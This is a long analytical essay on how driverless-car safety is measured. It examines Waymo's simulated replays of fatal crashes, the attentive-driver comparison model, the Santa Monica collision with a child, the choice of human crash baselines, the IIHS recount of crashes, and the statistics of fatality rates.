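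However, an error count can understate, as well as overstate, the most harm a machine could prevent. The 94% excludes the Camry crash because investigators attributed it to the tyres, but a cautious driverless car might have taken the bend slowly enough to avoid it. Hayward and Hofer's reviewers judged each death against the best care that doctors could have given. An alarm that detected a decline no doctor could have seen might save patients whose care contained no error, though only a trial could show whether it does. Lists of train accidents that investigators called preventable need the same caution.

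In medicine, whether a claim looks plausible can depend on which estimate of deaths from error is used as the limit. If a company said that its software could prevent 100,000 deaths a year from errors in American hospitals, that number would be well below Makary and Daniel's estimate of 250,000 but four times the total that Shojania and Dixon-Woods consider realistic.

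## Replaying fatal crashes with the machine in control

Anyone who argues from an error count assumes that a machine would have avoided a given crash. A replay tests that assumption by running the machine's software in a simulation of the crash. Waymo bases its claim about Chandler, Arizona, on a replay that its own researchers reported in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021).

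### From 107 crashes to 91 simulated drivers

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017, so they couldn't pick only the ones that suited the car. But the results are specific to Chandler. Single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of fatal crashes around Phoenix than in the rest of the country, and Chandler has more collisions between crossing vehicles than its neighbours do.

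Public agencies supplied records for 92 of the crashes, and Waymo dropped one because the road had changed too much since. In the other 91, the researchers considered only the first two parties to collide, or the only party if there was just one, for a total of 166. Waymo's software could not replace 29 motorcyclists, 17 pedestrians, 4 cyclists, 4 heavy vehicles or 2 vehicles with trailers, although these could still appear as the other party. The researchers excluded another 19 drivers who were on roads with speed limits above 45 mph or whose routes did not fit Waymo's map. That left 91 drivers to replace in 72 crashes.

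Of these drivers, 52 were initiators, who made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. The other 39 were responders, who had to deal with someone else's move. The labels do not indicate legal fault. In 19 of the crashes, Waymo replaced both drivers, one at a time.

An outside engineering firm worked out how everyone was moving before each crash, using police reports, diagrams, photographs, witness statements and any data recorders. The engineers did not know that Waymo was involved or what the reconstructions were for, so they had no reason to favour its car.

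Waymo then had to decide where to put the car, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose the original driver was doing 20 mph over the limit. Waymo's car keeps to the limit, so if it starts from the same spot it will reach the junction later, after the other car has gone. The simulation would then show a prevented crash that was only a matter of timing. To avoid this, the researchers lined up the two vehicles:

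1. They found the point at which the original driver began to brake or swerve, if there was one.
2. They removed that evasive action and extended both parties' paths to see where they would have met.
3. They worked out how Waymo's car would drive the same route with nobody in the way, and shifted its timing so that it would reach the meeting point at the same moment.
4. They started the car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, and let the software drive.

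Some initiators needed a different procedure. If the original driver had run a red light, the researchers first timed the car's approach as though the light were green, then switched the light to red for the actual run.

The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result. They classified each crash as avoided, mitigated (less severe than the original), unchanged or exacerbated, and compared severity by the estimated risk of serious injury.

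### What the car avoided

As a responder, Waymo's car avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%), made 4 milder (10%) and left 3 unchanged (8%). In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, and there was little it could have done. It avoided all ten crashes with pedestrians who had stepped or run into its path or were in its lane. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, it slowed down early enough that it never had to brake or swerve hard.

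As an initiator, the car avoided all 52 crashes. The study's descriptions show what the human drivers had done in each:

| Human driver's action | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Turned or pulled out across traffic that had priority | 24 |
| Ran a red light | 13 |
| Drifted out of lane or lost control | 10 |
| Failed to give way to a pedestrian | 2 |
| Ran into a vehicle stopped at a red light | 2 |
| Drove off with a skateboarder holding on | 1 |

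Much of this result follows from the study's definition of an initiator as a driver who did something unexpected, usually by breaking a traffic rule. Replacing that driver with software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane removes the cause of the crash. The car did not need an emergency manoeuvre in any of the 52 simulations. The 24 turning and crossing cases are a better test because the car had to judge a safe gap in front of an approaching vehicle.

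A car that reliably stops at red lights would still save lives, because drivers who run them kill other people. But the evidence that a driverless car does this has to come from driving on real roads. The 100% also covers only the 52 of the city's 107 fatal crashes (49%) in which Waymo replaced the initiating driver.

### Choices that help or hurt the score

Several of Waymo's choices probably make the car's results look better than they should. The simulated sensors performed at their typical level, but real ones sometimes do worse. The simulations also left out most of the surrounding traffic, which might have blocked the car's view. The road was dry in every crash for which the records gave the surface condition.

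Waymo also used a single reconstruction of each crash, although police files leave speeds and positions uncertain. Some of the junction crashes became near misses in simulation, and a small change in the other car's speed could have turned them back into collisions. Scanlon and colleagues point out that such changes could also have prevented some of the crashes that were only made milder. But as a responder, the car avoided 32 crashes and made only 4 milder, so errors could have lowered the score in more cases than they could have raised it. Running each case five times does not reduce this uncertainty, since all five runs used the same reconstruction.

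The exclusions are harder to judge. Leaving out crashes on roads where the car did not operate is reasonable, but the study has no result for 35 of the 107 crashes, including 15 for which no records arrived.

Waymo controlled the software, the simulator, the alignment and the scoring, which was everything except the reconstructions. It also considers any crash it learns about for inclusion in the scenarios it uses to test its software, so old crashes from a city where it already operates may not be a completely fresh test.

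Other choices put the car at a disadvantage. The most important is that the other road user never reacts in the simulation, even if the real one braked, although people often do something before a collision. When the researchers did not know exactly when a light had turned amber, they tried a range of timings and, if any led to a crash, reported the one with the highest injury risk. The alignment also disadvantages the car, because it forces a meeting that might never have happened. Someone who turned left in front of a speeding car might have had plenty of time to clear the junction if that car had kept to the limit.

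Nobody has quantified these effects, so it is hard to say whether 82% is too high or too low. I expect the pedestrian and red-light results to be more reliable than those for left turns, where all four of the milder crashes occurred and the car had very little time to react.

We also can't work out from the severity scores how many people would have lived. In the four milder crashes, the car's impact speed was 19% to 66% lower than the original driver's. In one, it fell from 39 mph to 13 mph, and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%. But someone died in the original crash, even though its estimated risk of serious injury was only 11%. Scanlon and colleagues explain that deaths are hard to model because they often have unusual causes, such as a victim's poor health.

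They also warn that their results "should not be viewed as a comprehensive safety impact estimate". One reason is that the replay does not count deaths the system might cause in new crashes.

### Comparing the car with an attentive driver

The 82% figure compares Waymo's car only with drivers who failed to avoid a fatal crash, because a record of fatal crashes leaves out drivers who stopped in time. Police reported that many of the Chandler drivers were impaired.

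Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used a tougher baseline in a 2022 follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. They compared the car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a simulated human driver who never looks away from the danger. The researchers acknowledge that no real driver is so consistently attentive.

The model's response time depends on the situation. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that traditional methods tend to predict responses too slow for fast-developing situations and too quick for gradual ones. In NIEON, the driver instead starts with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning. Analysts mark when the evidence against that expectation begins and when it is complete. A formula fitted to recordings of real drivers converts the interval between those two points into a response time.

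After that delay, the simulated driver brakes hard, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared (about 85% of the acceleration due to gravity) in just under 0.3 seconds. The researchers simulated braking alone, braking while steering left and braking while steering right. Slides by Trent Victor, a co-author, show that they counted whichever response turned out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing which response will work best, so this rule favours the simulated human.

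The comparison covered 16 of the 39 responder cases. It left out the 3 rear-end crashes, which neither driver could prevent, and the 20 cases in which Waymo's car avoided the crash without an emergency manoeuvre.

| | Waymo's car | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk in those 16 | 93% | 84% |
| Crashes prevented, out of 36, including the 20 avoided early | 32 | 30 |

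Against this baseline, the car's advantage shrinks to two crashes. That is too few to estimate reliably how much better the car is, but it looks more certain that it is better. In each of the six cases where the car, the simulated human or both crashed, the car had the lower injury risk, mainly because it responded sooner. In three of the six, the simulated human had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. Overall, 7% of the original injury risk remained with the car, compared with 16% with the simulated human.

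The attentive driver does not deserve credit for the first 20 crashes in the last row of the table, because NIEON covers only the emergency response. Until the conflict begins, it has the same speed and position as Waymo's car, including any early slowing. This makes sense if the aim is only to compare reactions, but it affects the comparison in two ways.

The simulated human drives better than many real ones. An attentive person may still drive at 50 mph in a 40 mph zone, but the model never speeds because Waymo's car does not. So attentive people with ordinary habits would probably have prevented fewer than 30 of the 36 crashes.

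It also prevents the simulated human from being more careful than the car. In one of the Chandler crashes, the real driver was driving just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's car drove at the limit, so the simulated human did too, and ended up with a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver. The comparison cannot credit a human for approaching more slowly, a limitation that became important in January 2026.

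### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

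The post does not name the model or give the simulated human's approach speed. The description fits NIEON, which would have started from the car's own 17 mph. If so, the 14 mph figure estimates only how fast an attentive person would have hit her after approaching at the same speed as Waymo's car.

A rough calculation shows how much the outcome depends on that speed. Suppose the driver takes one second to respond and then brakes as NIEON did in the Chandler follow-up. To hit the girl at 14 mph after approaching at 17, the driver must have first seen her from about 32 feet away. From the same distance, a driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit her at about 7 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph would have stopped about six feet short. Slowing down by 2 mph beforehand would have helped nearly as much as the machine's quicker reaction, which is equivalent to braking about a quarter of a second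 sooner. The car would also have stopped in time if it had approached at 15 mph and braked just as hard.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on autonomous vehicle safety, made this objection without the arithmetic. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the need for a panic stop, or would have taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release the video so people could see what the child was doing before she emerged.

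One answer to Koopman is that many people are not careful. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Responds Regarding Child Hit By Robotaxi* (2026) noted that the 14 mph figure is based on a human going no faster than 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, and an attentive driver going that fast would have hit the girl much harder. So Waymo's car may well have done better than the typical driver on that street and worse than a careful one, but Waymo didn't compare it with either.

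Waymo's post does not address the approach speed. The closest thing to a reply is in the Chandler follow-up, where Scanlon and colleagues say that their comparison covers only what happens once a conflict has begun, and that judging how well the car avoids conflicts would require another reference model. That largely concedes Koopman's point. NHTSA later asked Waymo for every simulation and analysis related to the incident. Waymo responded, but its answers appear to be redacted in the public copy, so outsiders cannot check how the company arrived at 14 mph.

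Two federal agencies are investigating. NHTSA opened its inquiry on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The document mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area.

The National Transportation Safety Board gave a preliminary account on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left. It was travelling at 17 mph, within the limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact.

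The Board also describes the scene differently from NHTSA, which had said that a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the Board, video shows five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. A driver who saw a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time might have expected a child to get out of one. Neither agency has yet published a finding on whether 17 mph was too fast.

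## Choosing the human comparison for driverless cars

Unlike a replay, a car's record on real roads includes crashes the car itself causes. Judging that record requires an estimate of how often people would have crashed driving the same miles. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% below the human rate Waymo uses, but only 62% below the national rate for human drivers on similar roads in 2022.

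### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The human and Waymo crash rates are both measured in crashed vehicles per million miles. For the human rate, researchers use a county's police records to count the cars and vans in crashes of a given severity, then divide by the miles such vehicles drove there. For Waymo, they count its cars in crashes of that severity and divide by its driverless miles.

Counting human crashes instead of crashed vehicles makes human drivers look safer than they are. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then hits someone else's car has the same crash rate as each of them, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated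 Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, explain how Waymo's researchers build their human rates and identify this mistake in five earlier studies. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, so the mistake understates the human crash rate by a factor of 1.78.

Counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes works for a small fleet because its cars rarely hit each other. But scaling up Waymo's prevented crashes to the whole country would count a crash between two human drivers twice, once for each vehicle.

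The human rate also has to come from the same place and the same types of road as the driverless rate. San Francisco's injury rate in 2022 was 3.3 times the national one. Leaving out freeways, as Waymo does, raises the human rate of police-reported crashes by 19% nationally and 33% in San Francisco.

The definition of a crash matters most for small bumps. Until June 2025, federal rules made Waymo report any contact that caused any damage. California drivers need to report damage only above $1,000, and many fail to report even that. Two published corrections for unreported crashes put the human rate in San Francisco, for crashes of any severity, at 10.5 and 17.6 per million miles, while a study that recorded ride-hail drivers working there found 64.9. Because the result of comparing all crashes depends so much on which rate is used, Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set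 off an airbag.

Towing can overstate the severity of driverless-car crashes because operators also tow cars that have only a damaged sensor. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) counted 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

### Two adjustments to the human rate

NHTSA estimates that 32% of human injury crashes never reach police records, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. The NHTSA estimate draws partly on a national telephone survey, uses data more than a decade old and has no confidence interval. It may also be wrong for particular cities. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend giving results both with and without the correction. Without it, Waymo's overall human baseline would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the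 estimated reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%.

Waymo does not correct for unreported serious injuries, although the police miss some of those too. When San Francisco's health department checked hospital records against police files, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants. Waymo's human baseline for serious crashes is therefore probably too low, which makes its cars look worse than they are compared with human drivers.

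The other adjustment, from *Dynamic benchmarks*, accounts for where in a city the cars drive. Waymo divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles there. If people have 8 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the reweighted human rate is 6.2, nearly double.

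Reweighting is right in principle, since a fleet that drives mostly downtown replaces mostly downtown driving. But it requires an estimate of how far people drive in each cell. If that estimate is too low for a busy downtown cell, the human rate there comes out too high, and the weighting magnifies the error.

### Waymo's results by city

Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, 82% fewer injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off. The airbag result is a useful check on the injury result because it isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. The 95% figure is less certain because it is based on only about 3 crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

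The injury rates by city, per million miles, are:

| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury crash rate varies little from city to city, but the human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. As a result, San Francisco accounts for about 498 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it prevented, with less than a third of Waymo's miles.

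The cars do best at intersections, where Waymo counts 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. They do less well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. An earlier, peer-reviewed version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections. Waymo's cars were not significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types it studied.

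### The Insurance Institute's recount

Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS removed from the driverless record the crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human record.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports covering July 2021 to December 2024 and merged the duplicates into 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents on private property, incidents with a person driving, and events too minor to count as crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car, which left 736. They read the operator's description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They always counted an incident if an airbag deployed, but usually did not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree,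 and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

They rated 80 crashes "yes" and 79 "maybe", and counted both groups. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

The result depends on judgement, but different judgements probably wouldn't reverse it. Only 25 of Waymo's 64 crashes were a clear "yes", and counting only those would raise the reduction to 88%. When Jang repeated the coding with a language model, the model classified 26.8% of the crashes as reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. If the extra crashes were spread evenly among the companies, Waymo's reduction would fall to about 61%.

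A harder problem is that the companies wrote the descriptions, and some blacked out part or all of the text. Jang found that the language model's answers tended to follow the company's version of events. In 26 crashes the point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Human readers may be less prone to this error, but nobody has tested that.

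The human benchmark is also rough. It includes trucks and motorcycles, and it covers whole urban areas, though Waymo served only part of them. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes in about half a million miles.

### Why the San Francisco figures differ

For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo compares its cars' rate of 0.67 per million miles with a human rate of 6.71, a 90% reduction. The IIHS compares 0.31 with 1.27, a 76% reduction. Both find the cars safer, but their human rates differ by a factor of 5.3. Over Waymo's 82.4 million miles in the city, the IIHS rates imply about 80 injury crashes prevented, while Waymo's imply 498.

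Published figures make it possible to trace most of the path from one human rate to the other:

| Human injury rate | Per million miles | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, whole urban area, 2022–2024 | 1.27 | |
| IIHS, whole urban area, 2022 only | 1.39 | 1.09 |
| Waymo, San Francisco County, 2022, unadjusted | 3.98 | 2.86 |
| The same, corrected for unreported crashes | 5.82 | 1.46 |
| Waymo's current baseline | 6.71 | 1.15 |

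The largest step is the change of area. Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County during the IIHS study, but the IIHS's human rate also covers Oakland and other surrounding places. In 2022, the county had about a tenth of the wider area's mileage but 30% of its vehicles in injury crashes. Without the county, the wider area's rate is about 1.1, close to the national figure of 1.2. So the city's denser, more dangerous streets could account for the entire factor of 2.86. However, the two studies used different mileage tables, and the IIHS often placed crashes by city name because coordinates were missing, so part of the step may be error in the data.

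The IIHS's decision to include trucks and motorcycles matters much less. Removing them changes San Francisco's rate of police-reported crashes by about 4%. The choice of years also has a small effect, which may come from a fault in the records. The number of injury crashes hardly changed in 2024, but the official mileage rose by more than a quarter.

The last step, from 5.82 to 6.71, is harder to explain. Reweighting probably accounts for much of it, but Waymo has also extended its baseline since the 2022 figures, and its mileage list now refers to the "San Francisco Bay Area".

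Waymo's rate also differs between the studies, at 0.31 in the IIHS study and 0.67 in the other. The IIHS figure comes from five crashes, so given chance variation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.73. The screening also removed many minor injuries. Across all companies, the IIHS researchers discarded 40 of the 95 incidents with a known or possible injury. If they discarded the same share of Waymo's incidents in San Francisco, its unscreened rate would have been about 0.54, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference from 0.67.

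Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5, and the IIHS's screening lowers the driverless rate by a similar factor. Both adjustments change the ratio between the two rates by about the same amount, so the main disagreement is over which area to use for the human rate. Teoh and colleagues argue that the wider area is reasonable, because people drive throughout it, and simpler to define. But the county is the better match for cars that replace trips inside the city. The IIHS's figure for Waymo is 92% below the county's unadjusted rate of 3.98, a slightly larger reduction than Waymo claims.

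The IIHS's reduction for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco looks much weaker, at only 35%, but the human crash record there is probably incomplete. Some Californian police agencies report few or none of their damage-only crashes to the state, and injury crashes make up 53% of the human total in the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix.

### Sober drivers, newer cars and professionals

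To take drunk drivers out of the human rates, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive drunk, and Waymo says no good local figures exist. But even if drunk drivers covered almost no miles, they would have to account for 82% of human injury crashes for the remaining drivers to match Waymo's rate. In the IIHS's earlier study of driver errors, alcohol, drugs, illness and sleep together accounted for 10% of crashes, which is probably too low because the survey did not cover the hours after midnight. If the true share were half, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than that of the remaining drivers.

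Newer cars are a tougher standard because they have better brakes, sensors and warnings. Swiss Re, a large reinsurance company, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which are demands for payment from other people. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury in 25.3 million miles. The property damage rate was 88% below that of all human-driven vehicles and 86% below that of models from 2018 to 2021. The injury rate was 92% and 90% below, respectively. Claims do not depend on police reports, and they largely leave out crashes that someone else caused. The injury result is imprecise because having two claims when about 20 were expected is consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

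Professional drivers may be the fairest comparison for a driverless taxi, but the data on them are poor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers there. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the Uber drivers', and Cruise's was significantly higher. Waymo's cars had driven only about a million miles without a driver by then, too few to conclude much about injuries.

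The other main source is the ride-hail study that found 64.9 crashes per million miles. University of Michigan researchers recorded 5.6 million miles of driving, with support from General Motors and Cruise, and Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark* presents the result as the company's main standard for its own fleet. A robotaxi company looks far better against 64.9 than against 10.5 or 17.6. The high figure may be accurate for bumps of every size, but Scanlon and colleagues found it unclear which events the study had counted as crashes. The figure also can't serve as a baseline for injuries, where the choice of baseline matters most.

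### Empty cars, slow streets, old software and remote helpers

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it can lower the injury rate without driving any better. Philip Koopman told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to do a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. He reasoned that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, while a taxi carries only its driver half the time and a driver and one passenger the other half.

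Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone, inside or outside the car, and that its airbags go off even when the car is empty. Since the reductions in airbag and injury crashes are both 82%, empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit. The IIHS data support this. Six of the 31 empty cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied ones. If every car had been occupied and the occupied cars' share had applied to all of them, Waymo's injury rate would rise by about 40% and its overall reduction would fall from 82% to 75%. Jang's larger sample, which includes other companies, gives an estimate of 72%. Neither estimate accounts for differences between trips with and without passengers. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, though extra traffic could cancel it.

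Henry Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also use faster roads. Both studies exclude freeways, which answers part of the objection. But in the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. At least a fifth of the human crashes happened on non-freeway roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Waymo's reweighting matches neighbourhoods, not individual streets, so a fast arterial and the quiet road beside it can fall in the same cell. This mismatch could bias the comparison of crash frequency in either direction, because slow, crowded streets have more conflicts. For serious injuries, it more likely favours Waymo.

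Waymo also pools its results over years of software changes. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo's recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses shows that a fault can affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo answers that recent miles dominate the total, that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it tests each release before using it. Recent miles do dominate, but a running total still changes slowly when safety does. If a new release doubled the injury rate and the fleet drove 50 million miles with it, the headline reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%. If the release were no safer than the average human driver, the reduction after the same distance would still be 69%.

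Remote staff help the cars when the software can't work out what to do. Missy Cummings argues that a safety claim means little without details of this "human babysitting", and the technology journalist Junko Yoshida points out that nobody outside the company knows how many helpers there are per car. Waymo says that its helpers supply information when the car requests it, and that the inspection company TÜV SÜD has audited the programme. The helpers are part of the service when the question is whether Waymo's service injures fewer people than human drivers do. They matter if someone credits the software alone for the safety record, or assumes that a much larger fleet would have as many helpers per car. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and blocked intersections.

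### The checklist and its authors

The rules for these comparisons come largely from *RAVE checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025). Researchers following it should match crash definitions, mileage, geography, road type and driving conditions, deal openly with differences in reporting, and give crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. The same increase in miles per crash can reflect very different safety gains. For example, an increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25% if it starts from 750,000, but by 50% if it starts from 250,000. Waymo says its analysis follows the checklist, which is on its way to becoming an international standard.

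Its 15 authors include several Waymo researchers, among them John Scanlon, Kristofer Kusano and Trent Victor. Eric Teoh and David Kidd, who wrote the IIHS study with a third author, are also on the list, as are the Swiss Re and Michigan studies' lead authors. This overlap means that the studies that support Waymo share some of their assumptions as well as their conclusions. It is hardly sinister in a small field, and it makes sense for researchers to agree on their methods.

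The IIHS chose its own method and paid for its own study, but it relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a tension between access and independence, since the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Waymo publishes enough for outsiders to repeat its calculations, but they cannot check the mileage itself. For its competitors, outsiders cannot even repeat the calculations. The IIHS notes that no federal rule requires companies to report how far their cars drive without a human, and that only Waymo volunteers the figure. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report this mileage by month and location.

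## From fewer crashes to fewer deaths

Waymo's cars have been in about 180 injury crashes, enough to compare them with human drivers, but very few of their crashes have been fatal. The company's data page gives no separate figure for deaths. In a line that Zipper quotes, The Economist concluded that robotaxis "are almost certainly saving lives", but it inferred this from less serious crashes.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

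Deaths are rare per mile even when people drive. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was lower than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the death-free run must be so long that a fleet as dangerous as people would manage it only 5% of the time:

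(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F ≈ 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover the required distance. Waymo's fleet, at over 4 million miles a week, would cover it in less than 16 months.

But 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same standard, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles, and a fleet with two needs about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a human-like death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet that is 20% safer than people would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

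A much safer fleet needs fewer miles, though not as few as the report's formula gives. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, but an exact calculation gives about 580 million. The lower figure cannot be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula uses a normal approximation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than about 30 events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises their calculation, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, on this ground.

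### Two fatal crashes in 127 million miles

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. In San Francisco, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, one of them a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was turning into a parking lot, landed in the path of another car and died.

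Waymo had one fatal crash per 63.5 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper in January 2026 that this gave Waymo a worse death rate than the average American driver, but he agreed that Waymo had not driven far enough for a clear conclusion. A 95% interval around two events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could have been between 0.2 and 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with the American average of 1.25 deaths.

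The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* objected that Raifman's comparison mixed two units. The human figure divides deaths by the miles everyone drives, while the Waymo figure counts a whole fatal crash against one car, even if six other vehicles were in it. Measured the same way as Waymo, people drive about 56 million miles per fatal crash involving their vehicle, which makes Waymo's record slightly better.

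Philip Koopman prefers to keep deaths per mile as the measure and divide each death equally among the vehicles involved. Waymo then gets a third of a death for the three-vehicle crash in Tempe and a seventh for the seven-car crash in San Francisco, or 0.47 in total. Adding the shares for all vehicles gives the correct number of deaths, but Waymo points out that this method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. Waymo's total also still rests on only two crashes, which is little evidence.

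The American average is a poor baseline because it includes freeways and rural roads that Waymo's cars were not using. Teoh and colleagues published a closer match in July 2026. In the urban areas where Waymo operated, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 involvements per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about 2.8 over Waymo's 127 million miles.

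Neither comparison was conclusive. If Waymo's cars had been exactly as dangerous as Raifman's average driver, they would have had two or more fatal crashes 47% of the time. The chance of two or fewer would also have been 47% if they had been exactly as dangerous as the local drivers.

Dropping both crashes because Waymo's cars did little to cause them would be fair only if similar crashes were also dropped from the human record. That record includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light.

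### The count through June 2026

Waymo's count of fatal crashes in its five reporting areas appears to have stayed at two while its mileage more than doubled. The company's total for crashes with a serious injury or a death was about three in both December 2025 and June 2026, which rules out a new fatal crash unless a police report is missing. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), which reviewed 78 of the more serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, mentions only the motorcyclist's death.

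| Human baseline | Expected in 127 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Waymo's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths per mile (Raifman) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2 |
| US deaths per mile, each death shared among vehicles (Koopman) | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.47 |
| US vehicles in fatal crashes (The Argument) | 2.3 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Local vehicles in fatal crashes, no freeways (IIHS data) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 2 |

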